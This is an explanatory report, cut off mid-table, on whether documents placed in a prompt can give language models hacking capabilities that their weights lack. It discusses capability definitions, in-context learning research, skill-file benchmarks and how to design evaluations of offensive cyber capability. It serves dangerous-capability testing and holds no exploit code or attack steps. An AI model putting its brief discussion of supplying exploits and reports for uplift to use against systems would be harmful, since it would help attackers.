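# Whether documents in a prompt can give a language model dangerous hacking capabilities that its weights lack

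## What it means for a capability to be in the weights or in the prompt

A large language model reads text and produces more text based on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, set during training and then fixed, that determine how the model responds to any input. The context is all the text the model can read while it answers, including the user's messages, documents fetched by a search, and the output of any tools it has used. Any user can change the context by typing, but changing the weights requires a copy of them and further training. Outsiders have copies only for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain.

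Developers, governments and security researchers test models for offensive cyber capability, the ability to break into computer systems. Suppose a model fails such a test, then passes once the tester adds a technical manual to its context. One could say that the manual gave the model the capability, or that the model already had it and the manual brought it out. These descriptions lead to different conclusions about how dangerous the weights are, and choosing between them requires some care about what "capability" means.

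### Terms

A model's context can include several kinds of text. The system prompt is text that whoever sets up the model places before the conversation to instruct the model throughout. Few-shot examples are solved instances of a task placed before the one the user wants done, such as three questions with answers followed by a fourth without one. Supplied documents are domain material that a tester adds, such as manuals, vulnerability reports, research papers or worked examples. Researchers call it in-context learning when any of this text changes what a model can do while its weights stay the same.

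An agent is a model that repeatedly uses a tool, reads the output and chooses the next step until it finishes the task. The harness is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts. Usage varies a little, and *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, also counts the system prompt as part of the harness. A skill file is a packaged set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs them. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it.

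A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and an exploit is code or input that makes a vulnerability do what an attacker wants. A CVE entry can describe a flaw without containing an exploit for it, so writing the exploit often takes further work. In a capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, breaking a deliberately vulnerable system reveals a secret string that proves success. Testers like CTFs because a computer can check the string.

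### Three ways to lack a capability

The claim that a model lacks a capability "in its weights" can mean at least three things, and a harmless example shows how they differ. Someone asks a programmer to draw a map with a particular software library, and her first attempt fails.

Perhaps she has used the library for years, but the request was vague, so she used another tool and produced something else. In that case she has a **hidden capability**, and a one-line reminder would be enough for her to make the map. The manual would also work, but only as a very long reminder.

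Perhaps she programs well but has never seen this library, which came out last month. She doesn't know what its functions do or in what order to call them, and encouragement won't help. With the manual, she can draw the map in an afternoon. This is **missing knowledge**, where she has the component skills but lacks a fact or a method. A model is in the same position with any library or vulnerability that became public after its training data ended.

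Or perhaps she cannot program, which is a case of **missing skill**. She still fails with the manual because she does not know how to combine the functions it lists. She could succeed only by copying out a finished program.

| | Plain request | Reminder, clearer instructions | Manual | Finished program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden capability | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Missing knowledge | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
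| Missing skill | fails | fails | fails | succeeds, by copying |

If a model fails at a plain request but succeeds when given a manual, a tester cannot tell from those two results alone whether the manual supplied missing knowledge or brought out a hidden capability. Hidden capabilities are plausible. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex, describes an experiment in which researchers placed three other solved programming problems before a new one, so the examples did not contain its answer. Codex wrote better code after correct solutions than it did with no examples, and worse code after solutions with subtle bugs. The researchers concluded that Codex could write better code than it wrote by default, and that its output tended to match the quality of the code in its prompt.

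Missing knowledge and missing skill are harder to separate than they appear in the table. A reader who has never practised a method may be unable to use even a complete written description of it. Exploiting a known vulnerability usually takes both facts about the affected software and skills such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why an attempt failed. Whether text in a prompt can build a skill, or only supply facts for skills the model already learned in training, depends on how in-context learning works.

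Capability is also a matter of degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on whether a form of further training creates new abilities, treats capability as a probability of success and sets two thresholds. Below the first, success is practically impossible, and above the second, the model solves the task reliably. Many tasks fall between the two. This range matters more for hacking than for medical advice, because an attacker can often see at once whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't. A model that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts has about a 64% chance of at least one success in fifty. That model already has some capability, so documents that raise its success rate from 2% to 40% have increased an existing capability.

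### The documentation gain

The size of a document's effect is easy to define. The baseline is the model's success rate after good elicitation but without the supplied documents, where elicitation means the effort to make a model show a capability it already has: clear instructions, suitable tools, enough attempts. The documentation gain is then

$$G = P_{\text{docs}} - P_{\text{base}},$$

in percentage points, with the same model, tasks and harness on both sides.

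Suppose a model solves 2 of 40 test tasks (5%) when given a bare request. The testers improve the instructions and fix a tool that kept crashing, and it solves 6 (15%). They then add the documents, and it solves 18 (45%). The documentation gain is 45 − 15 = 30 points. Subtracting the bare 5% instead would give 40 points and wrongly credit the documents with the 10 points gained from better instructions and a working tool. Those 10 points were hidden capability, in the sense used above. Even the 30-point gain may be overstated, because the score with documents may include capability that the testers failed to bring out without them.

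Research on skill files already uses this subtraction. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) runs each task three times with a skill file and three times without, averages within each task and then across tasks, and takes the difference, which comes out negative when the file does harm. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, a benchmark of 87 tasks from several fields, add a second measure, the normalised gain, which divides the difference by the room for improvement that the baseline left:

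$$g = \frac{P_{\text{docs}} - P_{\text{base}}}{1 - P_{\text{base}}}.$$

In the invented test, the share of the remaining gap closed is 0.30 / 0.85, or about 35%. Points gained and share of the gap closed can rank models differently. In the *SkillsBench* results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, and MiniMax M2.7, a weaker model, rose from 18.1% to 34.9% in the same harness. MiniMax M2.7 gained slightly more points (16.8 against 15.8), but GPT-5.5 closed a larger share of its remaining gap (32.6% against 20.5%). Anyone who reports that documents help weak models more, or less, should say which measure they mean.

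A gain near zero is also hard to interpret. The model may lack the component skills, the documents may be irrelevant, or an agent may never have opened them. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a test design that has no results yet, addresses part of this problem by comparing three conditions: no skill file, a file that a person has picked for the task, and a whole library in which the agent must find the right file itself. The paper points out that a person who picks the file has already done the hardest part, deciding which knowledge is relevant. A tester who gives a model the one useful chapter out of a thousand has also told it which chapter is relevant, information that the chapter itself does not contain.

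### The copied answer

It is tempting to define a model's capability as the best it can do with any text at all in its context. In symbols, for a model $M$ and a task $t$,

$$C(M,t) = \max_{d}\; P(M \text{ succeeds at } t \mid d),$$

where $d$ ranges over every possible document. The trouble is that "every possible document" includes the one with the finished answer. If the task is to write an exploit, some document contains that exploit, and the model need only repeat it. Any model that can copy text then scores close to 1 on every task whose answer fits into its context. The programmer who cannot program would count as an expert, and the weakest chatbot would tie with the strongest. A definition on which nearly every model has nearly every capability cannot help anyone rate risk.

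The question in this report's title can't be answered without limiting what the text may contain. In *SkillsBench*, Li and colleagues require a skill file to offer expertise for a class of problems and never the solution to a particular one, since that would make it "a hidden answer key". They ask contributors to write the files independently of the benchmark, and they reject any file that contains a task's file names, special constants or expected output, or commands copied from the reference solution. Dong and colleagues adopt the same rule.

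The rule excludes the extreme case but leaves a wide range of others. For a hacking task, a tester might supply a general textbook, an article on one type of vulnerability, the CVE entry for the flaw in question, a detailed technical report on that flaw, or a working exploit. Each document on this list leaves the model less to work out than the one before, because its author has already done more of the work. A 30-point gain from the textbook would be remarkable, but the same gain from the detailed report might mean only that the model can follow directions, which is a different finding, though still worth knowing.

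Attackers can paste a working exploit into the prompt whenever they find one, but an attacker who has a working exploit for the target hardly needs the model, and the danger comes from the exploit. The model would add something by adapting that exploit to a system on which it does not yet work. In that case, the adaptation is the capability to test, and the original exploit is an ordinary supplied document.

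### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a philosophical paper on model testing, Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to exclude the copied answer in a different way. They look at how the model succeeds and put no limit on the text.

They define a model as its weights and its architecture (the design of the network). They treat everything else that affects a run, including the system prompt and any documentation in the context, as a background condition. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Poor lighting may make him perform badly on a given day, but he still has the ability. If Kevin has already seen all the test vases and memorised their labels, however, a perfect score is no evidence that he can spot a forgery. The same problem arises for language models when the training data contains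 a test's problems or solutions, which is called contamination.

Roughly, on this account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More exactly, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across many instances of X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. "Trying" is shorthand for that explanation and doesn't imply that the model has intentions. The proposed test is to change the input. If the model is really doing X, its output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the wording does. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but if the user changes 23 to 24, the model still outputs 57, which shows that it was not adding.

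This rules out copied answers. If a model that only copies is given a finished program that draws a map of France and is asked for a map of Spain, it will draw France again. Harding and Sharadin's own condition excludes prompts in which the model succeeds by repeating what the user has told it.

Of the three ways a model can lack a capability, the account handles a hidden capability well. The model would succeed if it tried, so it has the capability, and the reminder made it try. The account's proponents suggest that few-shot examples work partly in this way. The account also handles a missing skill correctly, provided that no permissible text can build up the skill. The model attempts the map with the manual available and fails, and it can succeed only by copying.

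The account has trouble with missing knowledge. With the manual in its context, the model draws France when asked for France and Spain when asked for Spain, however the request is worded, so it passes the test for trying and it succeeds. The manual is a background condition, and the definition requires only that some suitable conditions exist. The model therefore counts as having had the capability all along, even if it would fail a thousand times without the manual. Taken literally, the definition makes it impossible for a document to give a model any capability, because every honest success with a document proves that the weights already had it. The definition thus settles in advance the question that a test with documents is meant to answer.

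The older definition in the Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, has the opposite fault. It counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, light retraining or a similar technique can get the model to do it, so long as the technique "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". This definition allows that a document could add a capability, but the paper gives no way to tell whether a technique has added a capability or harnessed an existing one.

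Harding and Sharadin offer a solution. Besides general capabilities, they recognise deployment-specific ones, for which the evaluator states which background conditions are fixed and which may vary. They have in mind cases such as a commercial chatbot, where users control only the prompt, but the idea applies here too. Drawing maps with the new library without the manual is a different capability from drawing them with the manual, and the programmer, or the model, has only the second. The documentation gain is the difference between the success rates on the two. The claim that a document "gave" a model a capability is then a claim about stated conditions, and a test can show it to be false.

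Their test for copying is weaker in cyber security than in arithmetic. They concede that for very specific capabilities almost any change to the input changes the task, and exploiting a particular CVE is a very specific task. Easy variations, such as a new target address or secret string, would not reveal copying, because a model could handle them by filling in a few blanks in a near-complete exploit. A tester needs variations that someone filling in blanks would get wrong, and building those takes expert work.

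A person using a model can supply part of a capability by finding the right report, pasting it into the prompt and correcting the model's mistakes. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what people can do with it, and note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that cannot create malware itself. Uplift studies measure this joint ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as comparisons of how people perform a task with and without an AI system. A documentation gain is narrower, because it covers only the effect of text on the model. The danger thresholds that developers set may need to cover the person as well as the model.

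## What a model can learn from text in its prompt

A programmer who lacks one fact can get it from a manual, but a manual does little for someone who cannot program. Whether the same is true of a language model depends on how it uses the text in its prompt and how much of its training that text can replace.

### How text in the context changes the output

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers, its vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The central step in each layer is attention, which updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, the model computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It compares the query with the keys of all positions up to $i$ and averages their values, giving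 more weight to the keys that match best. Leaving out a scaling factor,

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}.$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the context, and runs the model again.

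The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are part of the weights and stay fixed, but the model recomputes the coefficients $a_{ij}$ from the text in its context. A document in the context adds keys and values, which changes the averages and therefore the next-token probabilities for only as long as the document remains there.

Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, renamed its command-line tool from "huggingface-cli" to "hf". *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports that agents without a skill file reliably typed the old name, and that a file that gave the new name corrected this across several commands. Roughly, when the model is about to write the command, its query matches keys from the relevant lines of the file, and attention carries the new name forward. This makes "hf" more probable than the old name, which would be more probable based on the weights alone.

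A model has to learn the mechanism for this kind of copying during training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found a basic form of it in small models. Certain attention heads (a head is one of several parallel attention computations in a layer) find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it last time. This procedure is stored in the weights and operates on the text in the prompt. Their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational.

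### Recognising a task and learning one

Early experiments suggested that models learned surprisingly little from few-shot examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models solved classification problems, such as sentences marked as positive or negative, and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across twelve models, accuracy usually fell by only a few points. The examples still showed what kind of text to expect, which labels were possible and how to format an answer. That was most of what the models needed, because they could already classify the sentences.

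In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels on the examples in the prompt, so that every positive sentence was labelled "negative". A model that only recognises the task will ignore the flip and keep answering correctly, as small models mostly did. The largest models followed the flipped examples often enough to score well below chance against the true labels, so they had learned a rule from the prompt that contradicted their training.

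Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured task recognition and task learning separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They isolated recognition by labelling the examples at random, which left no correct mapping to learn, and isolated learning by replacing the label words with abstract symbols, so that the labels didn't reveal the task. Across 16 datasets and three model families, even small models recognised tasks, and recognition improved little with model size or more examples. Task learning appeared in the larger models and improved with more examples.

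"Learning" has a narrow meaning in these experiments. A model that learns to answer "@" for happy sentences and "#" for sad ones could already tell happy from sad, and the prompt only attached new labels. The models are also several generations old. Later, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) traced recognition and learning to different attention heads. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) concluded that in-context learning counts as learning in a mathematical sense. He also found that accuracy varied across formally similar tasks, which suggests that in-context learning generalises poorly to unfamiliar ones.

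*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of about 217,000 skill files and reports a more recent experiment that comes closer to the case of a supplied document. The researchers wrote 260 small tasks that each depend on an invented rule, such as a private checksum or number format, that nobody could guess from the task. They also tested ordinary programming and data problems that the models could mostly solve already. As a control, they used irrelevant skill files of matched length, because any added text might change a model's performance.

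| Pass rate | Familiar tasks, no files | Familiar tasks, files found by keyword | Familiar tasks, irrelevant files | Invented rule, not supplied | Invented rule, supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 83% | 84% | 0% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 92% | 93% | 0% | 99% |

On familiar tasks, files found by keyword did no better than irrelevant ones. On the invented rules, the right file raised scores from zero to near-perfect for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5. Sha and colleagues repeated the second test with real files, asking for details of particular scientific studies, such as reagent doses and sample sizes. The files raised scores from 0% to between 61% and 78%.

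These results are very strong evidence that text in a prompt can fill a gap in a model's knowledge. The testers had just made up the rules, so the weights could not have contained them, but the models applied them once they could read them. Removing knowledge from a trained model is another way to create such a gap. The tests don't show whether text in a prompt can also supply a missing skill, because every model could already do the arithmetic and text handling that the rules called for, and the questions about real studies required only values from the file. The models also answered in a single step, without tools or repeated attempts.

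### Theoretical limits on prompting

The attention formula shows one thing that a prompt cannot do directly. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, analysed what happens when someone places a fixed prefix before an input. Suppose position $i$ gives a share $b_{is}$ of its attention to the prefix vector $p_s$, and a share $\beta_i = \sum_s b_{is}$ to the prefix as a whole. The coefficients must still add up to 1, so all the old ones shrink by the same factor, and the output becomes

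$$o_i' = (1-\beta_i)\, o_i + \sum_s b_{is}\, W_V p_s.$$

If a position gave 60% of its attention to one word and 20% to another, and the prefix takes half of the total, the words now get 30% and 10%, which is still a ratio of three to one. The prefix scales down the old output and adds a mixture of vectors that do not depend on the input, but it does not change how much attention the parts of the input get relative to each other. Retraining can change that ratio because it can alter $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

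The result is exact for one attention layer whose inputs stay the same. In deeper layers the prefix has already altered the incoming vectors, so the ratios can shift, though only indirectly. Petrov and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, in which they trained a small network to sort numbers in ascending order and then searched for a prefix that would make it sort in descending order. They could not find one, even though the search could use any vectors, not only those of real words. Retraining the weights did make the network sort in descending order. A network trained on several tasks could combine them when given a suitable prefix, but it failed at a new counting task. They conclude that prompting can bring out and combine skills from training but may be unable to create one that needs a new pattern of attention.

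Other proofs point the opposite way. The same three researchers showed in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that, with suitable weights, a single attention head can approximate any continuous function if the prefix is long enough. Qiu, Xu and colleagues proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2024) that a fixed network exists that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The two sets of results are consistent because they concern networks with different weights. A network built as an interpreter can run whatever program it reads, as a computer runs new software on the same hardware, but a network that has only learned to sort has no means of doing so.

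Commercial language models lie somewhere between these two. They can follow written procedures, read code, and write out intermediate results for later steps to use. An agent can also run a script that came with a document, and the limits on attention do not apply to that step because the computer carries it out. According to the theory, a prompt cannot always do what retraining can, but it can sometimes do more than remind the model of what it already knows. How far a particular model gets with a particular document has to be measured.

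### New languages, rules and facts

The best-known test of learning a specialised skill from a book uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models material from a grammar, a word list and a set of translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In early 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

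*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested the book's translated example sentences separately from its grammatical explanations. Almost all of the improvement came from the examples. A much smaller translation model, retrained on the same sentences, did about as well. Grammatical information did help when the task was itself about grammar, such as labelling the parts of a word.

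The models could not have translated Kalamang without the material, so they had still learned something that was not in their weights. But they learned it by matching new sentences to similar translated ones, and hardly at all by applying rules from an explanation. If this is also true of technical manuals, a manual's worked examples may matter far more than its chapters of theory, and two manuals on the same subject could improve a model's abilities by very different amounts.

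*CL-bench* (Dou and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of new material. Experts wrote 500 long contexts containing invented, altered or very specialised content, such as the rules of a fictional legal system or the manual of an unfamiliar product, along with 1,899 tasks that depend on them. An answer must meet every item on a checklist to count. Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1%, so the contexts made nearly all of the successes possible. The models still failed at most of what a careful reader could have done with the same text. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and its score does not show the limit for current models.

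For new facts, a prompt can even work better than retraining. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models invented facts either in the prompt or through retraining, then asked questions that required a simple inference. For example, a model told that Femp is more dangerous than Glon should be able to infer that Glon is less dangerous than Femp. With some exceptions, models drew such conclusions more flexibly when the facts were in the prompt than when the models had been retrained on them. Petrov and colleagues showed that retraining can change more about a model than a prompt can, but a prompt can still be the better way to give it a page of information.

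### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* is the largest test of documents for agents, which do longer work than translation or question answering. For the latest version, Li and colleagues chose 87 tasks from 400 submissions and ran them with 18 combinations of model and harness, three times with skill files and three times without. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The pass rate rose most in natural science (42.0% to 70.8%) and least in mathematics (45.7% to 55.4%). Li and colleagues suggest that skill files help most where training data contains few examples of the specialist procedure.

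In one task, agents had to use river flow data to identify measuring stations at risk of flooding. Without files, they improvised a statistical method and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. With a file that named the standard distribution used by American hydrologists and the functions that fit it, they succeeded in 68.5%. In another task, agents had to create a spreadsheet with pivot tables. They loaded the data correctly but did not use the right part of the software library, and step-by-step guidance raised their success rate from 1.9% to 40.7%. In both tasks, the agents could already write working code but lacked knowledge of a suitable method.

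Several features of the design push up the average gain of 16.6 points, which was measured with well-matched files on tasks chosen because files help. Reviewers rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, and the files came from the top quarter for quality. An audit of the ten tasks with the largest gains found that their files often included ready-made scripts or the exact output format that the automatic checker required. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, criticise the files more sharply. For one task about flooding days, three files together supply the data service to call, the address of the threshold data and code that counts the days, which comes close to spelling out the solution.

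The measured gain also varies between studies. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* reran the 87 tasks, and GPT-5.5 gained 11.9 points from the files in OpenAI's Codex harness, compared with 19.7 in the original study. The same model gained 19.5 points in a different harness, OpenCode, but mainly because it scored only 24.1% there without files, compared with 42.2% in Codex. Its score with files was also lower in OpenCode. A poor harness can therefore make documents look more useful than they are.

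#### The security tasks

Seven of the tasks concern cyber security, and their average rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. They cover repairing known vulnerabilities, detecting intrusions, auditing software components and setting up fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program malformed input to expose flaws. Both attackers and defenders use fuzzing, but no task requires the agent to break into a system.

Essentially the whole rise came from two tasks: intrusion detection, which went from 0% to 81.5%, and the audit of software components, which went from 1.9% to 61.1%. Scores fell by 7.4 points on detecting stolen data leaving a network and by 3.7 on repairing a vulnerability. Since the mean gain over all seven tasks was 18.9 points, the other three, another repair and two on fuzzing, gained less than 3 points in total. The files helped agents follow an established analytical procedure. They made almost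 no difference, on average, to the four tasks that involve changing vulnerable code or looking for new flaws, which are closer to what an attacker does. The 18.9-point average is therefore not evidence that documents help with such work, though four tasks are too few to show that they cannot.

#### Files that made things worse

The average score was lower with files on 13 of the 87 tasks. Each task had 54 runs with files and 54 without, so even the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs, and some of the 13 drops may be due to chance. But the recorded runs show plausible causes, such as a file that prescribes a more demanding method than the task needs. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* reports a clear case in an exam-scheduling task, where the files favour a demanding optimisation technique. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved the task in all three runs without files and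 ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same files, though in one run it abandoned the recommended technique after getting stuck.

Length alone can also lower performance. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested 31 public skill files on 1,000 web-development tasks, with irrelevant files of equal length as a control. For some models, the irrelevant text caused most of the drop in pass rate. Others were little affected by the length, but the content of the relevant files lowered their pass rate by 1.1% to 1.4%. *SkillsBench* has no such control, so it cannot separate the effect of a file's content from the effect of its length, although irrelevant text seems unlikely to produce gains as large as those it reports.

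#### Files that the model wrote itself

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skill files in one session and solve the task in another. A self-written file contains no outside expertise, so if the curated files mainly brought out capabilities the agents already had, rather than adding new ones, self-written files should help too. Instead, the self-written files lowered the pass rate by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while curated files raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points for the same agents.

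The comparison is imperfect. In one group of 12 runs that Li and colleagues inspected, 10 agents never opened the files. In other runs, agents spent effort on writing the file that should have gone into the task. Some files contained confident mistakes, including a wrong unit that put an answer off by a factor of about a thousand. In an earlier version of the benchmark, cited in *SoK*, a survey of skill files by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), agents with self-written files scored only 1.3 points below the baseline, while the gain from curated files was almost the same as now (16.2 points). The size of the penalty is therefore uncertain, but neither version showed a benefit from self-written files.

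*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), a separate experiment with a better control, also found no clear benefit from files written by a model. Pass rates were 68.3% without files, 67.5% with model-written files and 66.9% with equally long guidance on office supplies, and the differences are within the margin of error. Together, these results make it harder to explain the gains from curated files as elicitation alone, since a model's own advice does not reproduce them.

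#### A weaker model with files and a stronger one without

With skill files, MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of the time, slightly more than GLM 5.1, a stronger model, did without them (32.7%). It also scored higher than its successor, MiniMax M3, did without files (29.7%). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that documents can partly make up for a smaller model. But the 2.2-point lead over GLM 5.1 is well within the margin of error, since the 95% interval around M2.7's score extends almost 6 points either way. The lead also disappears when GLM 5.1 gets the same files and reaches 58.4%. The result still matters when assessing M2.7 from its weights, because its score without files is only about half as high and anyone can add them.

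### When the agent has to find the right document

*SkillsBench* provides skill files with its tasks. Liu and colleagues removed this help in stages for 84 of those tasks, using a collection of about 34,000 public skill files.

| Pass rate | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill files | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| Curated files, agent told to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
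| Curated files, agent decides which to load | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches the collection, curated files included | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches the collection, curated files left out | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 20 points when it was given the right files and told to read them, but 3 points when it had only the files in the public collection. The other two models ended slightly below their baselines. Some of the loss occurs because agents ignore useful files. When Claude could choose which files to load, it loaded all the curated ones in only 49% of runs. With irrelevant files mixed in, that fell to 31%, and its pass rate was 43.5%. Search also accounts for some of the loss, since even the best method put only about two thirds of the curated files among its first five results. In the last row, the collection also had no files written for the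 task.

Files written for general use can still help a model if someone selects them well. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* replaced the benchmark's own file on 23 tasks with the public file that a model ranked as most relevant. GPT-5.5's score rose from 36.2% to 42.0%, compared with 49.3% with the original file. The score of the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B fell from 17.4% to 14.5%. Selecting files by the specific operations they support instead brought the two models to 46.4% and 20.3%.

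The form of the text matters too. *EconSkills* (2026) tested agents that look up economic data on live websites, using new variants of tasks that already had skill files. A matching skill file raised success from 41.0% to 49.3%, while the raw record of one matching earlier run lowered it to 7.0%, mostly because agents stopped too early. This seems to conflict with Kalamang, where nearly all the benefit came from the examples, but a long log of clicks is harder to imitate than a page of translated sentences. The skill files and raw records also differed in length and layout, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

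Liu and colleagues tried to recover the lost gains by letting each agent attempt the task, judge its own result without seeing the checker, and rewrite the files it had found into a new one. When the collection included the curated files, this raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2%. On a separate benchmark of command-line tasks not designed with skill files in mind, public files and rewriting together raised its score from 57.7% to 65.5%. When the collection lacked the curated files, rewriting left Claude at 37.9%, no better than before. Rewriting let the agent combine and sharpen information already in its documents, but did not supply what was missing from them.

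## Setting up a test with and without documents

Most of the experiments on skill files compared runs with a file to runs without one. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the file's information, because a file also adds length, hints at the kind of work expected and sometimes includes a script. To find out whether a document's information gave a model a hacking capability, an evaluator needs further comparisons and has to settle most of the design before the first scored run.

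### Choosing tasks and fixing everything but the text

The evaluator starts with tasks that the model fails without documents but that seem within its reach. Documents cannot add much where the model already succeeds, and if it cannot do any of the steps, the evaluator learns little about the documents from a gain of zero. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against tests that are too easy or too hard. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain and the United States. Partial progress is a good sign that a task is within reach, for example when an agent finds the flaw but cannot write a working exploit.

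A short pilot can identify tasks that the model fails without documents, but its scores should not count as the baseline. A model that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. If the evaluator keeps only the tasks with five failures, the model will do better on some of them in the next run by luck, and if that run includes documents, the documents will appear to have helped. The evaluator should therefore run the model again without documents to measure the baseline. The evaluator should also set some tasks aside for improving the prompt, the tools and the layout of the documents, and leave the scored tasks untouched until these are final.

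From then on, only the text changes, while the model, tools, token budget, number of attempts and scoring stay the same. The token budget can determine whether a model succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *More compute, more capability* that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. On one simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million.

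A document can change a test result just by saving tokens. Suppose an agent needs 40 million tokens to work out a network's layout and break in, a diagram of the network cuts that to 20 million, and the evaluator allows 25 million. The agent fails without the diagram and succeeds with it, although it could have succeeded without the diagram on a larger budget. If the test is run at several budgets and the gap between results with and without the document closes as the budget grows, the document mainly saved effort; otherwise, it probably contained something the agent could not work out for itself. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, suggests a similar rule for scores in general: a raw score is fine when extra spending barely changes it, but otherwise the measure has to take spending into account.

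The number of attempts allowed per task also affects the measured gain. If documents raise the success rate of a single attempt from 10% to 30%, the gain is 20 points. If the evaluator counts a task as solved when any of three independent attempts succeeds, the score rises from 27% to 66%, a gain of 39 points. Either measure is acceptable if the evaluator states which one they used.

### The four conditions

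The evaluator then runs every task under four conditions:

1. **Minimal prompt:** the task description and access to the tools.
2. **General prompt:** the same, with good instructions that contain no hacking knowledge. They might explain how the tools work and how many tokens remain, and tell the agent to check its answer before submitting it.
3. **Irrelevant text:** the general prompt plus unrelated material, such as a manual for accounting software, of the same length and in the same place as the documents.
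4. **Relevant documents:** the general prompt plus the documents under test.

METR's (2024) guidelines on elicitation offer a useful rule for distinguishing a general prompt from a document. If a model fails because it lacks a fact or hint that would help on nearly any kind of task, such as today's date or how its harness works, METR calls the failure spurious and tells evaluators to fix it. If the model lacks a fact specific to particular tasks, METR counts the failure as real. To count as part of the general prompt, text must be useful for tasks outside the field being tested, not just suitable for every task in the test. Otherwise, a hacking textbook would qualify whenever all the tasks involved hacking.

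With success rates written as $P$, the total rise from the first condition to the last splits into three parts:

$$P_{\text{docs}} - P_{\text{min}} = \underbrace{(P_{\text{gen}} - P_{\text{min}})}_{\text{elicitation}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{irr}} - P_{\text{gen}})}_{\text{added length}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{docs}} - P_{\text{irr}})}_{\text{content}}.$$

Here are invented results for two models on 60 tasks with five runs each, or 300 runs per condition.

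| | Minimal prompt | General prompt | Irrelevant text | Relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
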